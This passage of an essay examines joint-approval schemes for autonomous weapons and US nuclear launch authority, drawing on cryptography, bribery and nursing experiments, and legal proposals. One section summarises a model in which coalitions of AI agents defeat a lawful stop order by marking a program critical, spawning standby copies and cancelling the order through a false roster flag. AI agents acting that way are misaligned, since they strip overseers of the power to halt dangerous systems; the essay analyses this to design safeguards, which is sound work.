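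If a leader has already placed two loyalists among the five key holders, he can misuse the weapons if just one of the other three is corrupt, and the chance of that is 27%. This is a reason to have different institutions appoint the key holders and to stagger their terms, so that no leader can fill several places at once.

These percentages are illustrative, and real key holders are not independent. Three generals who trained together may share a view of who the enemy is, and a single missile could kill five officials who work in the same building. Cryptography can't correct for these dependencies. Connolly and colleagues assume that an attacker controls fewer key holders than the threshold, and their guarantee fails if the attacker hacks or appoints enough holders to reach it.

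The way the system issues shares can make key holders harder to replace, though. A president might dismiss all five by decree, but the drones would keep accepting their signatures until someone issued new shares. If issuing new shares required the cooperation of three current holders, the decree alone would not give the president control of the force. The president would have to coerce them, seize their devices or find another way to take control of the drones. But officials whom a new government had lawfully dismissed could use the same rule to keep their keys.

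### Approvals given in advance

A common objection to joint approval is that it is too slow for war. The computers in a scheme such as FROST need to exchange messages only twice, but the people who must read the order and decide may need minutes or hours. A missile defence system may have only seconds to respond. Jamming can also stop an approval from reaching the weapon.

Key holders can get around much of this by signing in advance. At each root zone ceremony, the operator signs a quarter's worth of material, divided into nine slots of about ten days. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so consecutive ones overlap. Staff publish them in turn without asking the officers again. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures would soon run out.

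A weapon could carry a similar permission, limited by area, time and type of target. For instance, three key holders might allow a squadron of drones to attack aircraft and missiles over a stretch of coast until midnight on Sunday. Each drone would check its position, the time and the target against those limits without needing radio contact. However, the limits are only as reliable as the drone's sensors. An attacker who falsifies satellite navigation signals might cause a drone over a city to calculate that it is still above the coast.

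The length of the permission also matters. Suppose each one lasts 24 hours and the key holders renew it every 12. The drones can then keep fighting through any break in communications shorter than 12 hours. But if the key holders change their minds just after a renewal and can't reach the drones, the old permission stays in force for almost a full day.

The designers also have to decide what the drones do when a permission expires and no new one arrives. If the drones stop, an enemy can disarm them by jamming the link for long enough, but if they carry on, a plotter can escape the key holders' control by jamming the army's own link. No single setting solves both problems, so the rule could vary by place. Permissions for air defence at the border could last for days, while any operation in the country's own cities, where speed matters less, could require fresh signatures.

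Advance approval can also be too broad. In a crisis, a leader might ask the key holders for permission to attack any armed group anywhere in the country for 90 days. If they signed, the leader would not need to ask them again during that time. Limits on area and duration, built into the weapon itself, would prevent the key holders from giving away their power.

### What a valid signature can't show

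A drone receives only its own orders, so it can't detect a general who splits a large deployment into many routine movements. One remedy is a quota, in which the ordinary signature threshold covers at most 500 drones within 50 kilometres of the capital and any additional drone requires the higher threshold. The key holders' own devices could keep the count and stop signing under the ordinary threshold once the quota is reached. If the general's staff kept the count, they could falsify it.

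Whoever can install new software on the drones can get around the signature check more directly, by deleting it or inserting a different public key. The manufacturer could put the check in a chip that nobody can alter, but then the army couldn't repair a flaw in it or replace a signature method that quantum computers had broken. If the check can be changed, a software update should need as many signatures as the most dangerous order, like a change to the command structure. This would still be a limited safeguard, because a judge asked to sign an update can't inspect a neural network for a secret loyalty and would have to rely on testers.

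A valid signature shows that someone used the private key, but not that the order was legal. The key holder may have misunderstood the order, trusted bad legal advice or signed at gunpoint. Requiring a court's signature would add a judge's opinion, but the drone would still check only for the judge's signature. Cryptography can't show how carefully people examine what they approve, so that has to be tested in experiments.

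### Which coalition could disable every safeguard

A force may require three of five signatures for orders but let two engineers approve a software update and one base commander use an emergency override. Its real threshold is then one person, because a plotter will choose the easiest route.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, offer a way to look for such routes. They model five AI agents that run a military's computing infrastructure, covering planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity and continuity of service. In their scenario, the government has lawfully ordered a dangerous autonomous program to stop. They ask which combinations of agents could restart it while each uses only its own permissions.

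The agents can defeat the stop order in two ways. In one, the scheduler labels the program as critical and creates a standby copy. The stop order doesn't cover copies made later, so the continuity agent can start the new one. In the other, the planning agent labels the program as critical, and the cyber-defence agent flags the official who gave the stop order as missing from the emergency roster. This flag cancels the order, and the continuity agent restarts the program. No single agent can defeat the stop order from the normal starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible coalitions can.

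The agents' permissions depend on four emergency powers, each approved by a different office. None of the four is dangerous alone, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations allow the agents to defeat the stop. An office that reviewed only its own power would find nothing wrong. An army could miss a danger in the same way if its weapons, software and emergency rules each had a separate reviewer, even a competent one.

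Sahoo and Shenk worked out these results by hand for rules they constructed themselves, without code or an experiment. The results show what a set of permissions allows, but not how often real systems have such gaps or whether AI agents would exploit them. The method still applies to weapons. An analyst lists every way to make the force act, finds the smallest group that can use each one, and treats the size of the smallest group overall as the true threshold.

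The number of people a plot needs can change over time. In the model, once the program has a critical label and a standby copy, the continuity agent can restart it without help. In an autonomous force, an unexpired permission or an emergency override that nobody cancelled could likewise reduce the number. An audit done when the system enters service may therefore be wrong six months later.

Every dangerous coalition in the model includes the continuity agent, because only that agent can restart programs. Blocking restarts works from all six starting states that Sahoo and Shenk consider, while a ban on labelling programs as critical fails if the program already has the label. This favours putting the signature check at the last step before a weapon acts, because every route includes that step. But for the block to hold when communications fail, the continuity agent must refuse any restart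 it can't confirm, which also delays legitimate programs.

The model also assumes that the government is acting lawfully and that the danger comes from the agents below it, but in an executive coup the government is the danger. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that their safeguards strengthen whoever controls them, and could make a security apparatus more obedient to a leader who already dominates the other institutions. They recommend dividing the stop, the monitoring and the recovery system among different offices, and testing the whole arrangement against an unlawful order from a senior official.

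## Experiments on whether a second approver acts as a check

The calculation that makes a 3-of-5 rule look safe assumes that each key holder decides independently. Experiments on cheating and bribery, and studies of nurses who check each other's work, suggest that people often don't. A second approver may add little protection, and in some experiments, having one made misconduct more common.

### Pairs who profit together

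In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had 20 pairs of people in Germany play a dice game. The first player rolled a die and reported a number. The second player saw that number, then rolled and reported their own. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Both players rolled in private, so they could lie safely.

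The game resembles a 2-of-2 rule, because the first player's lie pays only if the second player reports the same number. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported matches in 82% of rounds. Half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds. Another 36 people each played both roles and reported matches 55% of the time, so people also cheated alone, but less.

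When Weisel and Shalvi then paid the second player €1 regardless of the result, matches fell to about 42%. That is still more than twice the honest rate, so some people lied only to benefit a stranger. Paying the first player a fixed €1 instead reduced cheating by almost the same amount, although the second player could still profit from every match. People seem to cheat most when both partners benefit.

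One partner's cheating may also encourage the other to cheat. Five first players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match in every round. Only five of the second players in the other 15 pairs did so. The numbers are small, but a repeat in the United Kingdom showed a similar pattern, and doubling the payments there did not change the amount of cheating. This possible influence of one partner on the other is a reason for an army not to show key holders who has already signed.

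### Bribing two officials instead of one

Anti-corruption guidelines often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to approve a decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 participants in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, worth five cents each, and the experimenter tripled the offer. An official who accepted could keep the bribe and do nothing, or return the favour. Returning the favour cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16, and took 24 from outsiders, who were either other participants or the charity Doctors without Borders.

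In some groups, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they could chat for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the deal failed, so each official had a veto. Yet corrupt deals succeeded more often with two officials than with one. The success rate was 25% with one official, 47% when two officials each received a full bribe, and 42% when they shared one. If two officials had decided independently, and each had agreed 25% of the time, about 6% of deals would have succeeded.

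Many officials who objected at first later agreed. When each official received a full bribe, the two initially disagreed about returning the favour in 32% of cases, and 73% of these still ended in a corrupt deal. Of the 132 statements Schikora read in the chat messages, more than half were about how to earn more from the briber. Only 12% mentioned the harm to outsiders, and the partner usually answered these with an argument about profit.

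If the first vote had been final, and the officials had voted the same way, the success rate would have been about 24%. That would have removed the harm done by the second official but hardly improved on having one official.

Adding a second official also made small bribes less likely to succeed and large ones more likely. For a bribe of 2 units, Schikora estimates that a deal had a 15% chance of success with one official and 9% with two who each received the full amount. For a bribe of 9 units, the figures were 64% and 89%. The result for large bribes is worrying for an army, because a plotter can offer the key holders much more than money. However, the experiment involved only 28 pairs of officials, and its instructions were worded neutrally, without describing the payments as bribes.

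Other experiments give mixed results. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) contrasts Schikora's study with one by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, who put the second person on the briber's side. Two potential bribers had to agree, without talking to each other, before they could pay an official. The agreement requirement made no difference to bribery when they played once, but reduced it over repeated rounds.

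Horten suspected that communication explained the difference and tested this with 177 participants at the University of Passau. A firm could bribe two officials, and both had to accept for the bribe to succeed. Without a chat, individual officials accepted 50% of bribes, and both accepted in 25% of cases, the rate expected if they decided independently. With a 30-second chat, individuals accepted 52%, but both accepted in 41% of cases. Talking made the officials agree more often. They also rejected more bribes together, but this gave no extra protection because one rejection was enough to block a bribe.

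The experiment was a student project that paid participants in snacks, and the harm from each successful bribe was a torn sheet of blank paper. The statistical test also treated repeated decisions by the same people as independent evidence, which overstates the strength of the result. Still, the experiment shows how a group can lose the benefit of a second veto without any member becoming more corrupt.

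Key holders should sometimes be able to talk, since they may need to ask what an order is for, and one of them may know something the others don't. A more modest rule than a ban on discussion would have each key holder record a decision before any discussion and give a written reason for later changing a refusal to an approval.

### Second checks in hospitals

Bribery experiments test whether a second person resists temptation, but an approver may also need to notice a mistake or a misleading order. The closest evidence on this comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them.

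Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed the research and found too little evidence to say that two checks prevent more errors than one. Of the three good-quality studies they found, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only whether nurses carried out the checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which promotes selective use of double checks, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that the review mainly showed a lack of good studies. The objection is fair, because weak evidence of a benefit does not prove that there is none.

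In a later study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines to 1,523 children at a hospital in Sydney. The nurses nearly always did the required double check, but rarely independently. The second nurse usually had information from the first that could influence the result, which the study called a "primed" check. Primed checks were not associated with fewer or less serious errors than single checks. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

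*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip or rush double checks and how hospitals have tried to improve them. Common reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. Each nurse may also rely on the other to be careful, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double checks only in higher-risk situations and giving nurses the time and staff to do them properly. An army could require joint approval only for a few dangerous orders, because key holders who sign orders for fifty routine movements a day will probably stop reading the orders.

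Key holders who receive an AI system's recommendation with an order are in much the same position as the second nurse in a primed check. They see a conclusion before forming their own, and rejecting it takes more work than accepting it. If all five read the same model's summary, their approvals may reflect only one judgement, and a leader who controls the model could influence them all. The key holders could instead read the underlying evidence and write down their own view before seeing the recommendation. This would take longer, and the hospital research doesn't show how many more errors it would catch.

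### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned against assuming that this would make the facilities safer, and described three ways extra guards can backfire.

The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that disables the whole system. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first stops, but each extra engine could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Likewise, each extra guard could be working for the attackers. Organisations that pride themselves on loyal staff can overlook this danger. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* gives the example of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister killed by two of her bodyguards in 1984.

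The second is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect someone else to do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. For example, a government that trusted its approval system might automate more of its army than it otherwise would.

The effect of shirking depends on how quickly each person's attention falls as more people are added. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that the result changes greatly if each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The same calculation applies to key holders if any one of them can block an order. The table shows the chance that at least one key holder notices an illegal order, assuming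 that they notice independently.

| Key holders | No shirking | Each loses 15 points per added colleague | Each keeps 85% of their effectiveness per added colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 0% | 91% |

In both versions with shirking, most of the benefit comes from the second key holder. A sixth could be slightly or disastrously harmful, depending on a number that nobody has measured. Bunn finds the collapse to zero implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces. He adds that guards may fight harder when they have enough colleagues to win. Extra staff also make a two-person rule possible. Yellman (2006) also argues in *Redundancy in Designs* that the pitfalls have been exaggerated.

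Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. Adding guards reduced security when attackers could infiltrate the force, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation alone did not make security fall as guards were added. The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions and uses no data on real guards, so it can't settle the disagreement. For military approvers, common-mode errors seem the greatest concern, because one source of false intelligence could mislead every key holder at once.

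### What carries over to military approvers

The bribery and dice experiments involved small sums, anonymous players and, in many cases, students. Key holders asked to approve a coup could face prison if it failed, and soldiers or protesters might die. This could make them far more careful than someone whose decision only results in a torn sheet of paper. But they could also be afraid to refuse a commander who could end their career, a pressure that nobody in these experiments faced. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often a general would obtain five signatures.

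The experiments are more informative about an approver's incentives. In Schikora's and Horten's games, both officials could profit from taking bribes, like generals who have each been promised a ministry. None of the games included an approver who would lose if the deal went through. An opposition politician asked to approve the occupation of parliament would be in that position and would have a strong reason to refuse. A neutral official may be a weaker check, since Weisel and Shalvi's second players often lied even when they earned nothing by it. But an approver with opposing interests may also refuse lawful orders, so giving a single rival a veto over national defence would be risky.

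Distrust between plotters may also provide some protection. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma*, studied a game in which people could cheat the experimenter together but could also betray each other. People found it easier to cheat together when they could see what everyone in their group had previously reported, and betrayed each other more when they had less information. Publishing how each key holder votes could therefore help a plotter decide whom to approach. Keeping the votes secret would make this harder, but a court might need a sealed record to find out later who approved an illegal order.

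Secrecy could also protect key holders who refuse. Checking can make people unpopular even when nobody formally punishes them for it. In an experiment by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), participants could lie about their performance for money, and a leader chose whether to check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent. Key holders who regularly ask awkward questions may lose their colleagues' goodwill long before a president tries to dismiss them. Fixed terms and outside appointment can protect their jobs, but key holders will also need enough support in their own institutions to withstand being unpopular at headquarters.

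Armies could learn more by testing their approvers. Bunn describes exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear facilities, and recommends that people independent of the guard force design the exercises that measure how the size of that force affects the results. An independent team could likewise send key holders realistic but unlawful orders, some with a persuasive legal memorandum or a confident AI recommendation, and record who signs. Guards in Bunn's examples know when an exercise is taking place, which makes them more alert than usual, so the test orders would have to arrive unannounced among real ones. The test orders would also need a separate signing key that no weapon accepts, so that none could be carried out if enough key holders approved it.

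## American nuclear weapons: two officers at the bottom, one president at the top

American nuclear forces have relied on shared approval for more than sixty years. No officer can launch a nuclear missile alone. The president, however, can give a valid launch order without anyone else's consent.

### From the president to the missile crew

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase called the "football". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the case reportedly contains prepared war plans. If sensors detect an incoming attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. They describe the threat and the options, and the president decides how to respond.

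The president must then prove their identity to an officer in the Pentagon war room, using unique codes on a card known as the "biscuit." The war room writes the launch order, adds the codes that authenticate it and unlock the weapons, and sends it directly to the commanders of the submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. The defense secretary has no formal role. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, writes in *Loose Cannons* (2020) that the designers of this system wanted to enable the quick use of nuclear weapons, not to block it.

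The identity check depends on keeping the card secure. When a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his card, and the FBI found it in a hospital bin, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. The card doesn't unlock any weapon, so a thief would still have to pass for the president. The unlock codes come from the military's own command posts, so the locks themselves don't force the military to wait for the president. Procedures and colleagues stop officers at those posts from sending the codes without an order.

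The order to launch a land-based Minuteman missile goes to two officers in an underground launch centre. They compare its authentication code with one kept in a safe that has two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. If the codes match, they enter the unlock code and turn their launch keys at the same moment. The key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.

A crew of two officers normally can't launch missiles immediately on its own. Five crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and an immediate launch takes commands from two of them. A command from only one crew takes effect after a delay, during which another crew can cancel it. This is a 2-of-5 rule among crews, with a 2-of-2 rule inside each crew. Four people can therefore launch the squadron's missiles immediately, but stopping an immediate launch would take refusals from four of the five crews. If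 each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the launch would still go ahead 81% of the time.

The war-room officer can reject a wrong code and the crews can reject a message that fails authentication, but none of them has a recognised power to withhold approval from a genuine order. They have a duty to refuse an illegal one, as General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, reminded senators in November 2017. A senator asked him what would happen if the president ignored a lawyer's advice that a strike was illegal. Kehler replied that he would say he was not ready to proceed, but that he did not know what would happen next.

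A missile crew is less able to judge an order than Kehler would have been, because it receives a coded message that doesn't explain why the president wants the strike. The Congressional Research Service says doubts about legality are more likely to lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal. That discussion would happen near the top of the chain of command, if the president allowed it.

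### The two-person rule and the coded lock

The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or with the equipment and codes for launching one. Each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Almost all nuclear-armed countries claim to have some version of the rule, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

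The two-person rule still depends on the two officers not colluding. In 2014 the Air Force implicated more than 90 launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in cheating on proficiency tests. Some had sent others the answers, and many had failed to report it. Cheating on a test is far less serious than starting a war, but these officers worked in pairs, and they put loyalty to one another above their duty to report misconduct. This is a good reason to require a second crew at a different site.

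Requiring a second American officer also doesn't help if someone else takes the weapon. In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them already loaded on allied aircraft. In early 1961, the committee warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that American control over these weapons was inadequate. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went on the trip, later recalled seeing fighters with foreign markings and American bombs standing ready on a runway, guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. The soldier could have done little to stop the pilots from taking off.

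Agnew and engineers at the Sandia laboratory promoted a coded lock as the solution. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had suggested something similar in 1958, but the inspection gave the idea political backing. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, installed on American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. The link blocks a step the weapon needs to detonate, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. A pilot or base commander who had a bomb could no longer use it without the code.

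### Weapons that always work and never work

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the difficulty behind these devices in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never work otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. A coded lock stops a rogue pilot, but it also stops a loyal one if an attack destroys the headquarters that holds the code.

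American policy has moved back and forth between making retaliation certain and keeping control tight. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they were under attack and couldn't reach him, which made retaliation more certain but loosened control. Kennedy's locks tightened control but made retaliation less certain. The Navy, which worried about losing contact with submerged submarines, relied on crew procedures without an outside code until the 1990s.

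Armed forces can also quietly weaken a safeguard when they care more about always being able to launch. Blair said in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlock code for Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, so that crews would never lack it. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code, and the evidence is largely his memory against its statement. Either way, an inspector who confirmed that a lock existed would have learned little without also knowing who chose the code.

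Feaver's trade-off rests on the assumption that the order comes from someone legitimate. An army that always obeys the president would also obey orders to carry out an executive coup. To guard against that, the "never" side of the trade-off would have to cover some presidential orders too, and American nuclear command has no mechanism for this.

### Why the president decides alone

Sole authority is the power of one person to order the use of a weapon without anyone else's consent. It began as a restraint on soldiers. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, many lawmakers feared rogue generals and saw the president as the civilian check on them. According to Defense Secretary James Forrestal's diary, President Harry Truman said in 1948 that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. The same year, the National Security Council paper NSC-30 left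 the decision to the president, and the Defense Department restated the policy in 2024.

Blair said in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that Cold War planners worried that the military might act without civilian authority, and so assumed that the leader at the top would be sane. They put their safeguards lower in the chain of command.

Speed became the other reason. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine near the American coast would take half that. After allowing for detection, communication and the launch itself, some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Requiring the president to find two more people in that time could prevent any response before the missiles landed.

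Neither civilian control nor speed justifies giving the president sole authority over every use of nuclear weapons. Civilian control requires a civilian to decide, but other civilians, such as the defense secretary or members of Congress, could share the decision. Speed matters most when missiles are already in the air, and even then submarines could survive and retaliate later. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first may have days to consult others. The United States has never ruled out first use, and the president has sole authority over that decision too.

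*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) defends the current system, arguing that it has helped deter the use of nuclear weapons for more than seventy years. That record is a reason for caution about changing the system, but it doesn't show that sole authority over first use was necessary. Deterrence might have worked just as well if the president had held sole authority only over retaliation. In a poll cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority.

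### Three occasions when someone doubted the president

In 1973 Major Harold Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to become a missile launch officer. He later told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum that he had asked in class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The exact wording comes from Hering, but it is on record that the Air Force removed him from the training and that a board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. Hering disagreed with the Air Force's position that a launch officer did not need to know the answer, and the dispute ended his career.

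The Air Force's position had some logic. If every crew assessed the president's mental health before turning its keys, the missiles would be useless for deterrence and junior officers would be making the country's most important decision. But someone else then had to answer Hering's question, and nobody in the chain of command had that job.

The following year, defense secretary James Schlesinger reportedly tried to do it himself. Richard Nixon was close to resigning over the Watergate scandal, and some colleagues thought he was drinking heavily and behaving erratically. Soon after Nixon left office in August 1974, newspapers reported that Schlesinger had been watching for unusual orders to the armed forces. In the version that later became famous, Schlesinger had told commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out a nuclear order from the White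 House.

No one has found a written instruction, and accounts differ about who took part. Blair describes a "cabal" led by Schlesinger, Kissinger, the White House chief of staff Alexander Haig and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. If the instruction existed, it was an improvised veto by officials whom Nixon could have dismissed. Nobody tested it, so no one knows whether a commander who received an authentic order would have waited for Schlesinger's call.

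The evidence is better for January 8, 2021, two days after supporters of Donald Trump attacked the Capitol. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask what would stop an unstable president from launching a nuclear weapon. That day Milley also assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was stable and not about to attack. He then met with officers to review the launch procedure.

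Bob Woodward and Robert Costa based their account in *Peril* (2021) on interviews with unnamed participants. They wrote that Milley told the officers to involve him whatever orders they received, and asked each of them to confirm this. Milley agreed that the meeting took place but described its purpose differently. He testified to the Senate that he had reviewed existing procedures, had told the acting defense secretary about Pelosi's call, and had not tried to insert himself into the chain of command. In a memorandum to Congress that September, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, he placed himself in the "chain of communication". He would help authenticate an order and make sure the president was fully informed, but the president didn't need his agreement.

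Both accounts could be largely true, since following the procedure would normally mean including the chairman. Milley had no veto in either account. A president who wanted to avoid him could have gone directly to the war room, and the officers there would have had to choose between a lawful commander in chief and a general with no authority to stop the order. Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) treats the episode as a crisis of nuclear command and notes that Congress had not changed the law a year later.

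Informal resistance of this kind is risky even when it prevents a disaster, because officers who get used to deciding which presidential orders to delay could also delay the orders of a president they merely dislike. Formally requiring a second approval would make the power to refuse public and limit it to particular orders.

### Certification by two cabinet members

Two Columbia University professors, the political scientist Richard Betts and the lawyer Matthew Waxman, proposed such an approval in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017). Their proposal would not change the procedure for retaliating against a nuclear attack. For any first use, the defense secretary would have to certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. Each could have a designated substitute.

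The defense secretary's certificate would guard against stolen codes and false messages, and would also force the president to talk to the secretary. At present, an officer who thinks an order is illegal has to set a personal reading of the law against the president's. Under the proposal, the absence of the attorney general's certificate would give the officer a clear and sufficient basis for refusing.

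Betts and Waxman expanded the idea in *The President and the Bomb* (2018). They call the present custom of consulting advisers a "speed bump", because the president can override it, and want a "circuit breaker" instead. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair had given a practical reason to distrust the custom. Exercises and real missile launches by North Korea and others had set off emergency conferences over the previous decade, but notice often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined.

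Critics fear that the extra step would constrain the president. Betts and Waxman concede that it could matter in one case, a pre-emptive strike against an enemy who is visibly about to launch. But they argue that in a crisis it is very hard to tell whether an enemy is preparing to attack or to defend itself, and that the United States would do better to prepare conventional weapons for such a strike. Someone who thinks that only a nuclear weapon could destroy the target in time will still disagree, but only about a rare case in which a mistake would start a nuclear war.

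A more serious weakness is that the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. On October 20, 1973, in the same period as Hering's question, Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening. A president who wanted a certificate could work down the list of substitutes in the same way.

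Betts and Waxman hope the delay would give the cabinet time to use the 25th Amendment, under which the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve. A public wave of dismissals during a crisis would also warn the officers below. Betts and Waxman don't claim that the certificates would stop every president. The protection comes from the time the dismissals take and the attention they attract, so it would be weakest against a president who had filled both posts with loyalists months earlier.

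*The President and Nuclear Weapons*, published by the nuclear security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), suggests reviewing strike options before a crisis instead. Every prepared option for using a nuclear weapon would go through a full legal and interagency review, and the defense secretary would approve it after consulting other senior officials. This would add no delay in a crisis. But the reviewers would be judging a hypothetical strike, and a plan that is lawful as a response to an invasion may be unlawful when a president decides to use it.

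### Congress and the commander in chief

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a stricter limit that would give the decision on first use to Congress. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, which argues against such limits, describes the 2019 version of their bill. The bill would have required a declaration of war expressly authorising any use of nuclear weapons, unless the president had first determined that an enemy had launched a nuclear attack. It had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate. Members introduced it again in 2023, and another bill would have required the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order in a war that Congress had not declared. None of these bills has become law.

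Congress is much more independent of the president than the two cabinet members are, because voters choose its members and the president can't dismiss them. But it is slow, and it can't easily debate a secret strike. A president also might not need its consent when deciding to launch. Blair pointed out in the Princeton Alumni Weekly interview that a war may last for years, and that a president could make a terrible decision long after Congress had declared war. The bill also lets the president determine whether an enemy has attacked, so a president willing to lie could avoid asking Congress.

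The main legal objection is that the constitution makes the president commander in chief. On this view, Congress can decide whether the country goes to war, but it can't tell the president which weapons to use or make a subordinate's consent a condition of an order. But the constitution also gives Congress the powers to declare war and to make rules for the armed forces. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) sets out the case for Congress writing such rules for nuclear command. Congress has regulated nuclear weapons from the start. The 1946 act gave custody of them to a civilian commission, which could hand them to the military only at the president's direction.

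That precedent helps less than it seems to, because it took power from the generals and left the president's intact. Congress's power to declare war supports the Markey and Lieu bill better than it supports the certificates, since a nuclear first strike could start a war. Betts and Waxman defend the certificates as a way to ensure that orders are genuine and lawful while leaving every military option open. Courts usually avoid disputes over war powers, so Congress might have to enforce either rule by threatening to withhold money.

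This poses a dilemma for distributed control in general. If the president can dismiss the attorney general for refusing to sign, the law interferes little with presidential power but also does little to check it. If Congress protected the attorney general from dismissal, the veto would be effective but would face a serious constitutional objection. Betts and Waxman say a president could avoid the objection by adopting the certificates through an executive order. A later president could cancel the order, though they think this would be hard to do quickly without alarming the two departments.

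*Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law article on requiring several people to approve a launch, finds that reform proposals generally treat first use separately from a response to an attack. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, also thinks limits on a first strike are possible but changes to the rules on retaliation are unlikely.

### Rules on AI in nuclear command

Governments have been more willing to keep machines out of the decision to use nuclear weapons than to add people to it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on the need for human control over the decision itself. Neither statement is binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026,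 updated November 19) says it is unclear whether the United States and China have followed up on the 2024 agreement.

Congress stated as policy in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The section has no penalty or enforcement procedure.

Congress considered a firmer rule in 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The House committee's version was less specific on military AI and left more to the Pentagon. The House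 passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). By early December Congress had not enacted a final version.

The difference in wording matters for the missile crews. If the Air Force replaced them with software that launched as soon as it received a valid order, the president would still make the decision, so the Senate's ban might not apply. The 2025 policy seems to offer more protection because it refers to human actions in carrying out the decision. But someone could argue that an action by the president or the war room was enough. A clearer rule would specify how many people must act and at which stages.

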